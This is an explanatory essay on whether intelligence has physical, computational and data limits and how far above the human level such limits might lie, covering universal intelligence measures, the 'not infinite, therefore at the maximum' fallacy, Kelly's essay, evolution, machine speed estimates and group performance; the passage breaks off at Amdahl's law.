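# Physical limits on intelligence, and why a limit need not be near the human level

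## What it would mean for intelligence to have a limit

A mind or machine has finite matter, energy and time, and it observes only part of the world, all of which limits what it can do. Philosophers and computer scientists have long asked where that limit lies and how close humans come to it, and the question has gained practical interest with the prospect of AI systems more capable than people. Some writers place the limit far above the human level, which here means the performance of skilled people each working alone at a task. Others hold that people, or present AI systems, are already close to it. Still others think it hardly matters where the limit lies, because extra intelligence achieves less and less in the world.

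A *limit*, or bound, is a level of capability that no system can exceed, given stated resources or the laws of nature. *Headroom* is the distance between a present level of capability and that limit.

### A working definition, and four questions

We can't estimate how far intelligence could increase without some idea of what it is, and the word has no agreed meaning. In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed many definitions by psychologists and AI researchers into one: an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions. Its environment is whatever it has to deal with, from a board game to the universe. An agent that cannot predict the results of its actions will choose badly, so the ability includes prediction. Consciousness and understanding matter to this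 definition only where they change what the agent does.

A limit on intelligence is a limit on how well an agent can *expect* to do with the information it has, so luck does not count. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who answers "yes" gets the note. By the 13th round any sensible player has noticed this and says "yes" again, but this time the questioner shoots him. A less intelligent player might have said "no" and lived, but "yes" was still the intelligent answer given what the player knew.

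People who disagree about the limit are often answering different questions: whether a limit exists, where it lies, how far below it people and present machines are, and whether that distance matters in practice. Knowing that a limit exists does not answer the other three. In chess, for example, a limit exists because there is such a thing as perfect play, but nobody knows what perfect play looks like, or whether it wins for White or only draws. People play some way below it, since computers have been beating the best human players since the 1990s. Whether that gap matters depends on what is at stake in the game.

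In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) draws similar distinctions when he asks what could prevent an intelligence explosion, in which machines design more intelligent machines, which in turn design better ones. Humans might already be at or near the upper limit of intelligence. Alternatively, there might be plenty of room above the human level, but each generation might improve on the last by less, for example by 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. Gains that keep halving in this way compound to only about 21%, so progress would stall there even if the limit were much higher. Or intelligence might increase without improving the capacities people care about, such as doing science or waging war. Stalled progress or useless gains would therefore not be evidence that the limit is close.

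### Physics, computation and data

Limits have three main sources, of which physics is the most familiar. London and Sydney are about 17,000 kilometres apart, and no signal travels faster than light, so a person in one city who telephones the other with a question must wait at least about a tenth of a second for the answer, however fast either person thinks. Physics also sets a minimum amount of heat that a computer must give off when it erases a bit of information, called the Landauer limit.

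A player can have all the facts and still lack the computation to work through them. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a world that consists only of noughts and crosses. The best strategy there is easy to find, and no one can behave more intelligently than a player who follows it. Chess also has a best strategy, and a simple procedure would find it by following every line of play to the end of the game and picking the move with the best guaranteed result, but no computer has come near finishing that search. Hutter says the universe may contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, though probably not a perfect Go player, and that it is easy to design a game that even a computer made from all that matter could not play perfectly.

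Legg and Hutter's Two Coins Game illustrates a limit set by data. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether none, one or two will show heads. A right guess wins both coins. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time. The best policy is always to guess "one", which earns 50 cents a round on average. A child who follows this policy does as well as any conceivable machine. Half the guesses will still be wrong, and this is the *irreducible error*, the error that remains for the best possible predictor given the information available.

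Now suppose the coins are bent, so that each lands heads nine times in ten. Two heads then come up 81% of the time. An observant player who switches to guessing "two" earns an average of 81 cents a round, while one who keeps guessing "one" earns 18. Intelligence helps here, but only up to a new limit of 81 cents. That limit applies to players who know only the odds, so a player who could film the coins in the air might do better.

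More data does not always raise such a ceiling. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) point to cases where a larger sample cannot supply the missing facts. A doctor who gives a patient treatment A never sees how that patient would have done on treatment B, and a trial with ten times as many patients has the same gap. Filling it takes either a different type of data or an assumption about the unseen outcomes, and the stronger the assumption, the less credible the conclusion. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current types of AI will handle these problems better than people do. That may be right, but the missing outcomes limit both people and machines, and this does not show that people have reached the limit. Dominitz and Manski also complain that researchers commonly fill such gaps with conventional assumptions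 that lack credibility, which suggests some room for improvement.

### A measure with a top score

How far people stand below a limit depends partly on the ruler. The best-known ruler, IQ, is no help at all. Psychologists adjust IQ scores so that the average comes out at 100, and a score tells only where someone stands among other people. If everybody became twice as good at every puzzle overnight, the next edition of the test would still put the average at 100. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure instead, partly because one machine might outperform another by many orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). They proposed this one:

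Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent, and the environments are all those that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward stays within a cap. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, where reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one millionth.

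The weights express Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Nearly everyone would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers but gives 58 next, and an agent that favored such formulas would do badly in most simple worlds. A specialist such as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores low, because it excels in a single, fairly complex environment and fails in almost all others.

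This measure has a finite top score by construction. Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which the total reward cannot exceed 1, and the weights add up to at most 1, so no agent can score above 1. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that, for a close variant of the measure, every score lies strictly between 0 and 1, because some environments give full reward whatever the agent does and others give none. The highest score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment it might be in and every future that might follow, then takes the action with the best expected result. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but Leike and Hutter prove that ordinary programs can in principle come as close to its score as one likes, because a program could look up AIXI's early moves in an enormous stored table.

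We can infer very little about human intelligence from this. Legg and Hutter cap the reward to keep the totals finite, and the cap would apply whether the best possible agent were slightly better than a person or incomparably better. Nor can anyone calculate a human score directly from the formula. Legg (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, notes that the measure is computable only asymptotically, meaning that a calculation can approach the true value but never reach it, which makes a practical test hard to build. Hutter doubts that people are already near-optimal at reaching their goals, but says he cannot rule it out.

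A deeper problem with the weights is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more precisely on the "reference machine" that runs the programs. Leike and Hutter prove that for any agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score very close to the maximum. Such a machine gives most of the weight to a world where all reward stops permanently once the agent departs from the favoured behaviour. Leike and Hutter regard these machines as unnatural, though nobody has yet satisfactorily defined a natural one. Legg and Hutter had expected that, for highly intelligent agents, the choice among simple machines would make little difference. Dominitz and Manski reject the weighting altogether because they know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real.

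### Changing the scale

Even a sound measure would leave a choice of scale. Suppose perfect chess scores 1 and three programs score 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. They seem to be approaching a limit. Hutter then converts each score I to 1/(1 − I), so the same programs score 10, 100 and 1,000 on a scale with no upper limit. He finds the original scale more plausible, since a gain of 0.001 on it looks like a tiny gain in intelligence. But he also says that among agents close to perfection, a tiny margin might decide who survives, as split seconds decide a race.

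Chalmers makes the matching point that if the argument for an intelligence explosion succeeds on one measure, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. Taking logarithms turns scores of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 into 1, 2, 3 and 4, so what looked like runaway growth becomes steady growth. The inverse of Hutter's formula maps the same scores to values below 1. Chalmers therefore admits only measures that agree well enough with intuition. He counts a system as superintelligent only if it is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, which is stricter than the usual requirement of far exceeding the best people in nearly all intellectual work. He also shows that one can make the argument about a specific capacity, such as programming skill, without using the word "intelligence".

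Rescaling a measure of ability changes the distances between scores but not their order. An unbeatable player of noughts and crosses, for example, is unbeatable on any scale. Whether anything could outperform the best humans is therefore a factual question that doesn't depend on the scale, though whether people are "close" to the top partly does.

### FLOP and orders of magnitude

It helps to state claims about headroom in quantities with a natural unit, such as seconds, joules or computer operations. The usual unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step by a computer, and FLOP/s is the rate per second. Hutter repeats an estimate of 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the human brain, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil published in 2005. It rests on counts of neurons and synapses, simulations of tiny parts of the brain, and a comparison between the auditory cortex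 and speech-recognition software. The estimate is old and rough, and it spans a factor of ten.

Because these estimates are so rough, it makes sense to count in factors of ten. An error of one order of magnitude could erase an estimated fivefold gap between the brain and a physical limit, but a billionfold gap, which is nine orders of magnitude, would still be at least eight.

FLOP, however, measure how much computation a system uses, not how capable it is. Better software does the same job with fewer operations, and researchers who speak of *effective compute* count such savings as if they were extra hardware. Faster hardware, meanwhile, does not always add capability. A perfect noughts-and-crosses program on a computer a thousand times faster would move sooner but play no better. Even if hardware can still improve by three orders of magnitude, capability need not improve by the same factor.

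Where the limit lies matters for catastrophic risk because many threat models, or accounts of how AI could cause a disaster, assume systems far more capable than people. If the limit were just above the best human minds, the threat models that depend on a machine outthinking everyone would fail, but others would still hold. Chalmers notes that a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would still produce at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion, and Hutter expects artificial minds to be as cheap to copy as any other software. Even a low limit on intelligence would allow a thousand copies of a competent engineer, each working a hundred times faster than the original.

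## Why "not infinite" does not imply "already at the maximum"

Some people argue from the mere existence of a limit that the human mind must be near it. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Everything physical is finite.
2. Intelligence depends on physical things, such as brains and computers.
3. Therefore intelligence has a finite limit.
4. Therefore people are at that limit, or close to it.

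The last step does not follow, because nothing in the first three lines shows where the finite limit lies. Chess and noughts and crosses are both finite games, but people play only noughts and crosses perfectly. If finiteness alone put people at the limit, they would play chess perfectly too.

The conclusion can still be true in a particular case, as it is for noughts and crosses. We know this because the nine squares can be filled in only 362,880 orders, and a computer can check them all in a moment. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) gives checkers as another game that researchers have solved completely, so play cannot improve any further. In both cases the evidence came from working through the game itself. A claim that people are at the limit in science or strategy needs similar evidence, about the task or about the brain.

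Some people do offer such evidence. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles for testing AI systems, describes intelligence as a ratio that measures how efficiently a mind turns experience into general knowledge. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, where further gains are marginal once the ball is nearly spherical. Towell quotes and disputes this passage in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, and reads Chollet as thinking that humans have about reached that point. That may be wrong, but it is a claim about how far away the limit is, and it doesn't rest on finiteness alone.

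### Six ways to prove that a supernova is harmless

*Harmless supernova fallacy*, by the AI safety writer Yudkowsky (2017), collects six arguments that would make almost anything seem safe, including an exploding star. The most relevant here is "bounded, therefore harmless", which says that a supernova can't be infinitely energetic, because that would violate the laws of physics, so a flame-retardant jumpsuit should be protection enough. The premise is true, but the argument allows only for infinite energy or a manageable amount, and a finite amount can be far more than enough to kill the person in the jumpsuit. The argument about intelligence makes the same mistake if it allows only for infinite minds and human-level ones.

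The other five arguments on Yudkowsky's list are:

- *Continuous.* Temperature rises smoothly, with no point at which things become "super" hot, so better versions of today's heat-resistant materials will cope.
- *Varying.* Some places will be cooler than others, so we can stand in one of those.
- *Mundane.* A supernova can't burn through time itself, so we'll be fine.
- *Precedented.* Hydrogen bombs already produce "super" heat, and governments have managed those.
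- *Undefinable.* People from Greenland and people from the equator disagree about what counts as warm, so the whole idea of heat is too vague to worry about.

No sharp line separates a clever machine from a superintelligent one, and no machine could know everything, but neither fact tells us how capable a machine could become. In *From AGI to ASI*, the Google DeepMind researchers Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) say that a superintelligence would not be all-powerful, and that nobody can be certain it could cure aging or restore the climate. They still take seriously the possibility of systems that outperform large organizations of people.

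The list shows that these are bad arguments about anything, but not that AI resembles a supernova. Yudkowsky's answer to "varying", for example, relies on the fact that even the coolest spot near a supernova is too hot to survive. An AI system might be brilliant at mathematics and hopeless at running a factory. The analogy can't settle the factual question of whether such weaknesses would give people any protection.

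A commenter on the Arbital page where the list appeared asked whether the fallacy was just a new variant of a straw man, and thought a bundle of familiar fallacies did not deserve a new name. The complaint about the name is fair, since Yudkowsky himself classifies the arguments mostly as false dichotomies and continuum fallacies. He quotes nobody who argues this way, but some people do, at least roughly. The novelist Hugh Howey, in his blog post *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*, starts from the speed limit on objects in space and the fact that entropy has no antidote, and ends by saying that computers will more likely hit "a limit similar to ours, but at some multiple beyond us". We cannot infer from the speed of light whether that multiple is two or two billion.

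Howey does offer one piece of evidence about how far the limit is from the human level. He says the best chess engines' improvement has slowed at a rating a little over 3,500, while the best people seem stuck at around 3,000. A 500-point gap predicts that the weaker player will score about 5 points in 100 games, though the comparison is rough because people and engines mostly play in separate pools. A limit "similar to ours" would therefore still leave people losing nearly every game. Howey also says that we do not yet know whether there is a level computers won't reach, so his is a mild case of the fallacy.

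### Kelly's question

Kelly (2017), the founding executive editor of *Wired*, gives a better-known example in his essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He attacks the belief that intelligence "has an infinite scale", arguing that since temperature, space, time and speed are finite, reason should be too. He then questions the common assumption that the limit is far above us, as we are above an ant. He asks "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?" and "Why can't we be at the maximum?" Alternatively, he suggests, the limits may be only a short distance away.

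Read literally, this passage does not contain the fallacy. Kelly asserts that intelligence is finite and then asks where the limit lies, which is the right question. At the end of the essay, he admits that he could be wrong and that the chance of some kind of AI singularity is greater than zero. He also argues separately that intelligence has many dimensions and that thinking achieves little without experiments, so his case does not depend on this passage alone.

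However, the passage leans toward an answer that Kelly has not justified. After asking whether the limit might be close to us, he immediately asks why we believe that intelligence can "continue to expand forever". A person could think the limit is a million times above the human level without believing that intelligence can expand forever. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Ord (2026) studies equations in which capability reaches infinity on a definite date, but he is not sure that anyone in the field expects this. People in the field expect the equations to stop fitting before then. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog reply to Kelly from the university's technology policy center, argues that a superintelligence doesn't have to be limitless and that "it only needs to outperform us".

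Another reply, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, also grants Kelly that intelligence is finite. It objects that he offers no explicit evidence for a limit near the human level, only an apparent lack of evidence for the alternative. It does read him as implying that trade-offs between mental skills become too severe soon after that level, which seems fair. Kelly poses a good question but does not answer it, and a reader who thinks he has answered it commits the fallacy of inferring "already at the maximum" from "not infinite".

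Kelly says in his own essay that artificial minds already exceed people in certain dimensions, citing the calculator's arithmetic and Google's memory. He also says that squirrels remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years. By his own account, then, people are not at the maximum in arithmetic or memory. These examples don't show whether people are close to the maximum in the work that matters most, such as science and strategy.

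### A sprinter and the speed of light

Kelly's comparisons with physical quantities count against his argument once we put numbers on them. Speed has a limit, as Kelly says, but that limit is the speed of light, about 300 million meters per second. This is some 24 million times the top speed of the fastest sprinter on record, about 12.4 meters per second.

Temperature has a finite limit at each end, and measurements show that the lower one is nearly within reach while the upper one is far beyond anything in daily life. Physicists have cooled atoms to within a billionth of a degree of absolute zero. They have also briefly heated matter to about 5 trillion degrees. The human body is at about 310 degrees above absolute zero, so any upper limit must be more than ten billion times our own temperature.

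Even if people are near the limit for human bodies or brains, they need not be near the limit for everything else. A defender of Kelly could reasonably object that the speed of light is the wrong limit for a sprinter, since muscles, tendons and lungs give out long before relativity matters. The best runners may be close to the most that a human body can do, and the same may well be true of brains. But machines don't share the body's limits. NASA's Parker Solar Probe has passed the Sun at about 192 kilometers per second, over 15,000 times as fast as the sprinter.

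*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) suggests that intelligence might have a limit that emerges from complexity rather than directly from physics. Its example of such a limit is Dunbar's number, which puts the number of stable relationships in a human social group at between 100 and 250. But the example gives little support for a fixed ceiling, because Dunbar's number comes from a correlation between brain size and group size in primates. A limit that rises with brain size need not stop a machine that can be much larger than a human brain.

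### What finiteness does to the odds

Suppose we know only that the limit is between 0 and 20 orders of magnitude above the human level, on some agreed scale such as useful computation per second. Suppose also that we give each order of magnitude the same probability. The chance that the limit is near the human level, meaning within one order of magnitude of it, is then 1 in 20, or 5%.

Learning that the limit is finite rules out none of the possibilities on our list, because all of them were already finite. The chance that the limit is near therefore stays at 5%.

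Raising it to 50% takes evidence that separates near limits from distant ones. The odds on a near limit start at 1 to 19. By Bayes' rule, we multiply the odds by how many times likelier the evidence is if the limit is near than if it is far:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | near) / P(evidence | far)

Raising the probability that the limit is near the human level from 5% to 50% requires evidence that is 19 times more likely if the limit is near that level than if it is not. Evidence that is only three times more likely raises the probability to about 14%.

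Learning that intelligence has a limit should change the estimates of someone who thought there might be none. Suppose this person gives a 20% chance to there being no limit and spreads the other 80% evenly over the same 20 orders of magnitude. The chance of a near limit starts at 4% and rises to 5% when the person learns that a limit exists. For someone who began with a 50% chance of no limit, it would rise from 2.5% to 5%. The shift is in Kelly's direction, but it can never take the chance above 5%, because learning that a limit exists only rules out the possibility of no limit and leaves the others in the same proportions.

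The even spread is only an illustration, so the 5% is not an estimate. The same reasoning would start at 50% if the range were two orders of magnitude instead of 20, and a different scale would also change the numbers. Whatever the spread, finiteness doesn't change the odds for anyone who already accepted it, so a person who began at 60% for good reasons should stay at 60%.

Ord's equations suggest one kind of evidence that could move the odds, at least for AI systems. If A is the present level of capability, k sets the pace of growth and K is the ceiling, the simplest model of growth toward a limit is:

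dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

In this model, capability A grows at a proportional rate of k(1 − A/K), where K is the ceiling and k is the rate with no ceiling. If the ceiling is twice the present level, growth is already half as fast as it would be without one. If the ceiling is 100 times the present level, growth is only 1% slower, and no one can measure AI progress that finely. A marked slowdown would therefore suggest a nearby limit. In practice, a shortage of chips, money or data could also slow progress, so a slowdown would be weaker evidence than the equation implies.

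### Who has to prove what

Kelly asks those who believe in a distant limit for their evidence. But Walsh questions both positions, seeing no reason to suppose that human intelligence is at or near the limit, and equally little reason why the limit must be far beyond us.

This is fair as a statement about what anyone has proved in general. But two unproven claims need not be equally likely. A limit at or close to the human level has to fall within a narrow band, whereas a higher limit could be anywhere above it. *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay on the assumption that superintelligence would be practically unbounded, calls it a bit suspicious to assume that humans are so near the top. Walsh himself recalls that Copernicus and Darwin taught people that they were less special than they had believed. He uses this to deny that human intelligence is a tipping point past which progress would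 run away, but it is an equally good reason to doubt that human intelligence is the ceiling. The assumption would be less suspicious if someone showed why the limit should coincide with the human level, for example that evolution had pushed brains about as far as any thinking system can go.

The burden of proof also depends on what a person wants to conclude, and pointing out that nobody can prove the opposite doesn't meet it. Someone whose threat model needs a machine a million times more capable than people should explain why the limit is high enough to allow one. If someone says we don't need to prepare for superhuman machines because people are already at the maximum, they should give evidence that we are.

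### The same mistake in reverse

A distant limit also doesn't imply that machines will reach it, which is an opposite mistake that people who expect superintelligence can make. The Parker Solar Probe is the fastest object people have built, and light is still about 1,500 times faster. Hutter similarly expects the laws of physics to prevent an AI singularity in the strict mathematical sense, but adds that engineering difficulties and other obstructions may stop the process well before that.

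Even the absence of a limit would not guarantee much progress. Yampolskiy answers the view that diminishing returns must halt progress by citing the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, whose terms keep shrinking while their total grows without bound. The mathematics is correct, but the series grows extremely slowly. If each term stood for a year's progress, the total would pass 10 after about 12,000 years and 20 after about 272 million.

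Nor does the fact that people are below the limit mean that the limit is far above them. A machine's outperforming every person at some task shows only that the limit for that task is at least as high as the machine's score. Take the even spread over 20 orders of magnitude again, and suppose a machine is 26% better than the best person. That rules out only the lowest tenth of an order of magnitude, and the chance that the limit is within one order of magnitude of us falls from 5% to about 4.5%. Walsh, who expected in 2016 that machines would surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, still doubted that runaway growth would follow and saw little reason to think that the limit must be far above us.

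## The view that the limits lie far above human minds

Other writers see reasons to place the limit far above human intelligence, beginning with how human brains evolved. Chalmers accepts that physics and the principles of computation may limit intelligence, but he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached or come close to the upper bound. Life is more than 3 billion years old and our species roughly 300,000, so it would be quite a coincidence if evolution had reached the limit so recently and in our own lineage.

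A limit near the human level would be less of a coincidence than it seems, because only an intelligent species can ask where the limit is. If asking took nearly the highest possible intelligence, every species that asked would be near the limit. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best-known statement of the case for a distant limit, thinks humans are more likely to be near the minimum intelligence needed to build a global civilization. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, and human brains hardly changed between then and the Moon landings. A species that starts building a civilization as soon as it is able to will be only just intelligent enough to do it. This is a good reason not to treat the human level as special, but it doesn't show how far above that level the limit lies.

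### What evolution could and could not do

Evolution keeps a change only if it helps straight away, so it can get stuck on a design that no small step would improve, even if a very different design would be much better. Engineers can throw a design out and start again, which Chalmers calls "hill-leaping" as opposed to hill-climbing. A commenter at Econlib (2013) says that human inventions, such as fiber-optic cable and interplanetary spacecraft, often far exceed their nearest biological competitors.

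On the other hand, brains have evolved for hundreds of millions of years under strong pressure to be efficient. The human brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* argues that even if evolution or surgeons got around the narrow birth canal, physical limits would soon block the obvious improvements, such as more neurons or faster exchanges between them. Jacob Cannell, in *Brain Efficiency*, estimates that the brain's wiring, given its layout, is within about a factor of ten of the energy limit for sending signals.

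People who expect a distant limit can accept all of this, because efficiency is not the same as ability. The human brain evolved to run on about 20 watts, in an animal that had to find its own food. A machine that needed 1,000 times as much power to do the same thinking would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. An animal that needed that much power would starve, but an employer might find the cost reasonable.

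In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky also interprets the growth of our ancestors' brains as evidence that the benefit of additional brain was rising, presumably because the wiring had improved. A large brain needs a lot of energy, so evolution enlarges it only while the benefit of the extra tissue outweighs that burden. If the benefit was rising, our ancestors had not reached a plateau. But the benefit he means is reproductive success, and a bigger brain could also have become worthwhile because food became easier to get, even if each extra neuron added no more thinking ability than before.

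### The constraints that machines escape

Bostrom's book lists ten advantages that digital minds would have over biological ones, five in hardware and five in software. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the list. These are some of the main contrasts:

| | Human brain | Digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the basic parts | Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second | A processor completes about 2 billion cycles a second |
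| Speed of signals inside | At most 120 meters per second | Up to 300 million meters per second |
| Number of parts | Just under 100 billion neurons, which have to fit in a skull | As much hardware as the owner can house and power |
| Working memory | Four or five items at a time | Probably much larger |
| Fatigue and aging | Tires within hours and declines within decades | Neither |
| Reproduction | Slow, and each child starts out knowing nothing | Any number of exact copies, with their knowledge |

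Slow nerve signals limit how large a brain can be while still working as a unit. If a signal must get from any part of the brain to any other and back within a hundredth of a second, the brain can be at most about 60 centimeters across. An electronic system meeting the same requirement could be about the size of a dwarf planet, which is eighteen orders of magnitude larger by volume.

That comparison is correct, but slow signals are not what keeps human brains small. A sphere 60 centimeters across holds about 80 human brains, and sperm whales already have brains five times the size of ours. Energy and birth seem to be tighter constraints, and they don't apply to machines either. In The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel points out that artificial networks aren't constrained by metabolism, a limited list of genes or a skull that has to fit through a birth canal.

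The software advantages are stranger because nothing in human life resembles them. A billion copies of a program could pool their memories every hour, so that each knew what any had learned. Researchers could add neurons to one region of a simulated brain, see whether it helped, and undo the change if it didn't. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, describes how a simulated person could do without sleep. Someone could save a copy of the person while they were rested and keen, then delete the tired version later and start the saved copy. Sotala was describing a possibility, and whether it would be ethical to treat a simulated person this way is a separate question.

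We can't infer from a long list of advantages how much more a machine could achieve, because removing a constraint helps only if it was limiting performance. Bostrom supports the list by comparing humans with other apes. Our brains are about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's, and we have a space program. But the wiring of our brains changed along with their size, and sperm whales have larger brains than we do but no space program. We can reasonably conclude that more hardware can make an enormous difference when the right organization comes with it.

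### Ten thousand times faster

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares put a number on one of these advantages. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, they start from the fact that a transistor can switch on and off billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. They then suppose that it takes 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of a single spike, the pulse that a neuron sends when it fires. Taking one billion switches a second, the sum is:

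1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000

At this rate a machine would get through a year of human thinking in about 53 minutes, and a 40-year career in a day and a half.

The 1,000 operations are steps that happen one after another. A neuron's state might take hundreds of transistors to represent, but they can all switch at once, so using more of them takes more space and power but no more time. Only steps that must wait for earlier ones slow the machine down. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine 999 separate influences on a pulse as it travels, each depending on the one before, and consider this a very generous allowance.

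The allowance covers passing a spike along, but not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no consensus on how much computation this takes, though they would be surprised if the shortest possible chain of steps were much longer than a thousand. If it were 100,000 steps, or 100 times longer, the machine's speed advantage would fall from 10,000 times to 100 times, which would still make it a very fast mind. The advantage would disappear at 10 million steps.

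In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), Ege Erdil objects that real AI systems do nothing useful in a single tick of a processor's clock. His example is the A100, an AI chip that ran at up to 1.4 billion ticks a second. Language models work mainly by multiplying large grids of numbers, and the chip needed about a ten-thousandth of a second to do one multiplication efficiently. A typical model had to do about 200 of these in sequence to produce each token (a word or part of a word). That took about a fiftieth of a second, so the model could write about 50 tokens a second. Erdil describes this as not too far from human reading speed, and in a later comment he puts it at perhaps 20 times the speed of a fast typist.

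Erdil is right about how AI systems ran in 2024, but Yudkowsky and Soares offer their estimate as a lower bound on what physics allows. The same transistors could be used to build a very different machine. An engineer who works on AI chips replied to Erdil that a machine with a separate circuit for every connection in its network could run about a million times faster than a brain. For a model with 175 billion connections, it would need as much silicon as about 310,000 of the top AI chips at the time. Erdil answered that a single chip of this kind for a brain-sized network would cover about 2 square kilometers, and that the time light takes to cross it would limit the clock to about 300,000 ticks a second, or fewer if signals had to cross more than once. The engineer suggested spreading the circuits over thousands of chips with optical links. Even 300,000 ticks a second would be 300 times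 the rate the engineer assumed for the brain. The dispute is therefore about how large the speed advantage would be and what it would cost, and neither of them shows that human speed is a ceiling.

The pace of human thought is also poorly understood. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) estimates that a person's overall throughput is about 10 bits of information a second, while the senses take in about a billion. It describes both this gap and the brain's inability to think about more than one thing at a time, despite having billions of neurons, as unexplained. A designer might find a way around whatever causes these limits, but the same cause might also apply to machines.

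### Speed is not quality

A faster mind is not necessarily a better one. Chalmers doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, summarizes the three kinds of superintelligence he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only faster. A collective one consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. The guide compares the three to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better cakes.

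The 10,000-fold estimate covers only the speed of thought. Events in the outside world would not speed up, so an experiment that takes an hour would feel to a mind that fast like more than a year of waiting.

Bostrom replies that any one kind of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. A fast mind could use its centuries of extra thinking time to design a better mind. This seems plausible for a mind that already does good research, though it assumes that the design problem can be solved by thinking for long enough. Speed would also matter even if the quality of thought didn't improve, and the writer Gwern Branwen points out in *LLMs can be faster* that no law of nature limits thought to human speed.

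### What the differences among people suggest

A separate argument starts from the differences in intelligence between people. A person could, in principle, have more of some of the things that cause these differences. The Econlib commenter points out that nobody carries all the gene variants that raise intelligence, and that someone who did would be much more intelligent than anyone ever observed.

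Suppose, as a simplification, that 1,000 places in the genome affect intelligence, and that a coin toss decides whether a person gets the helpful version at each. The average person would have 500 helpful versions, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of about 16. The luckiest of 8 billion people would have about 600, a little over 6 standard deviations above the average, while a person with all 1,000 would be almost 32 above. The human population is far too small to produce such a person by chance.

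The calculation counts genes, though, and ability might not keep rising in step with them. Men's heights, for example, have a standard deviation of about 7 centimeters, so a man 32 standard deviations above the average would be about 4 meters tall, and his heart and joints would probably fail long before he reached that height. Brains may have similar problems with energy or heat. Still, the argument gives good reason to think that even biological brains could be somewhat better than the best we have seen. How much better depends on where the side effects begin, and a machine would have different side effects.

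The same commenter notes that ten times the usual number of neurons would be far outside the range of human variation. Sotala cites studies that find that brain size correlates with intelligence among people, among rats and across species. But the correlation among people is modest, and extending it to a brain ten times as large would be a guess.

Another form of the argument is that small differences in intelligence can matter a lot. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter from an e-book on the intelligence explosion, calls the human level "a narrow, accidental, temporary marker". It says that Einstein's lead over a village idiot is tiny compared with the village idiot's lead over a mouse. If so, a short step beyond Einstein might have large effects. Chalmers makes a similar point by comparing Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designs nothing of importance.

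Turing's example is less clear, because the logician Alonzo Church reached an equivalent result about the limits of computation in the same year, 1936, and building the machines took large teams. A small difference in talent may affect who achieves a result first but not whether someone achieves it.

### What groups can do

A more direct argument comes from teams. No single person could design and build a modern airliner, but companies do it regularly. Since the human level refers to people working alone, an aircraft company already performs above it. This is evidence against placing the absolute limit at the level of the best individual.

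This refutes only the simplest version of the claim that people are at the maximum. A defender could say that the real limit is what a well-run community can do, and that humanity has already reached it. Besides more thought, groups have more hands, instruments and years. After physicists first isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, the early experiments needed little more than a flake on a surface with a few wires attached. A researcher in the field, commenting on *Superintelligence 5*, recalls that each later experiment was substantially harder than the last. A thousand people could not have done that work by thinking alone.

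Nor do groups always beat their best member. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-ranked chess player, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with the help of strong young players. Kasparov won. Some problems depend on one long chain of thought, and adding people does little to shorten it. Sotala quotes Amdahl's law, which makes the point exact for computers. If a fraction f of a job can be split among n processors, then:

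speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

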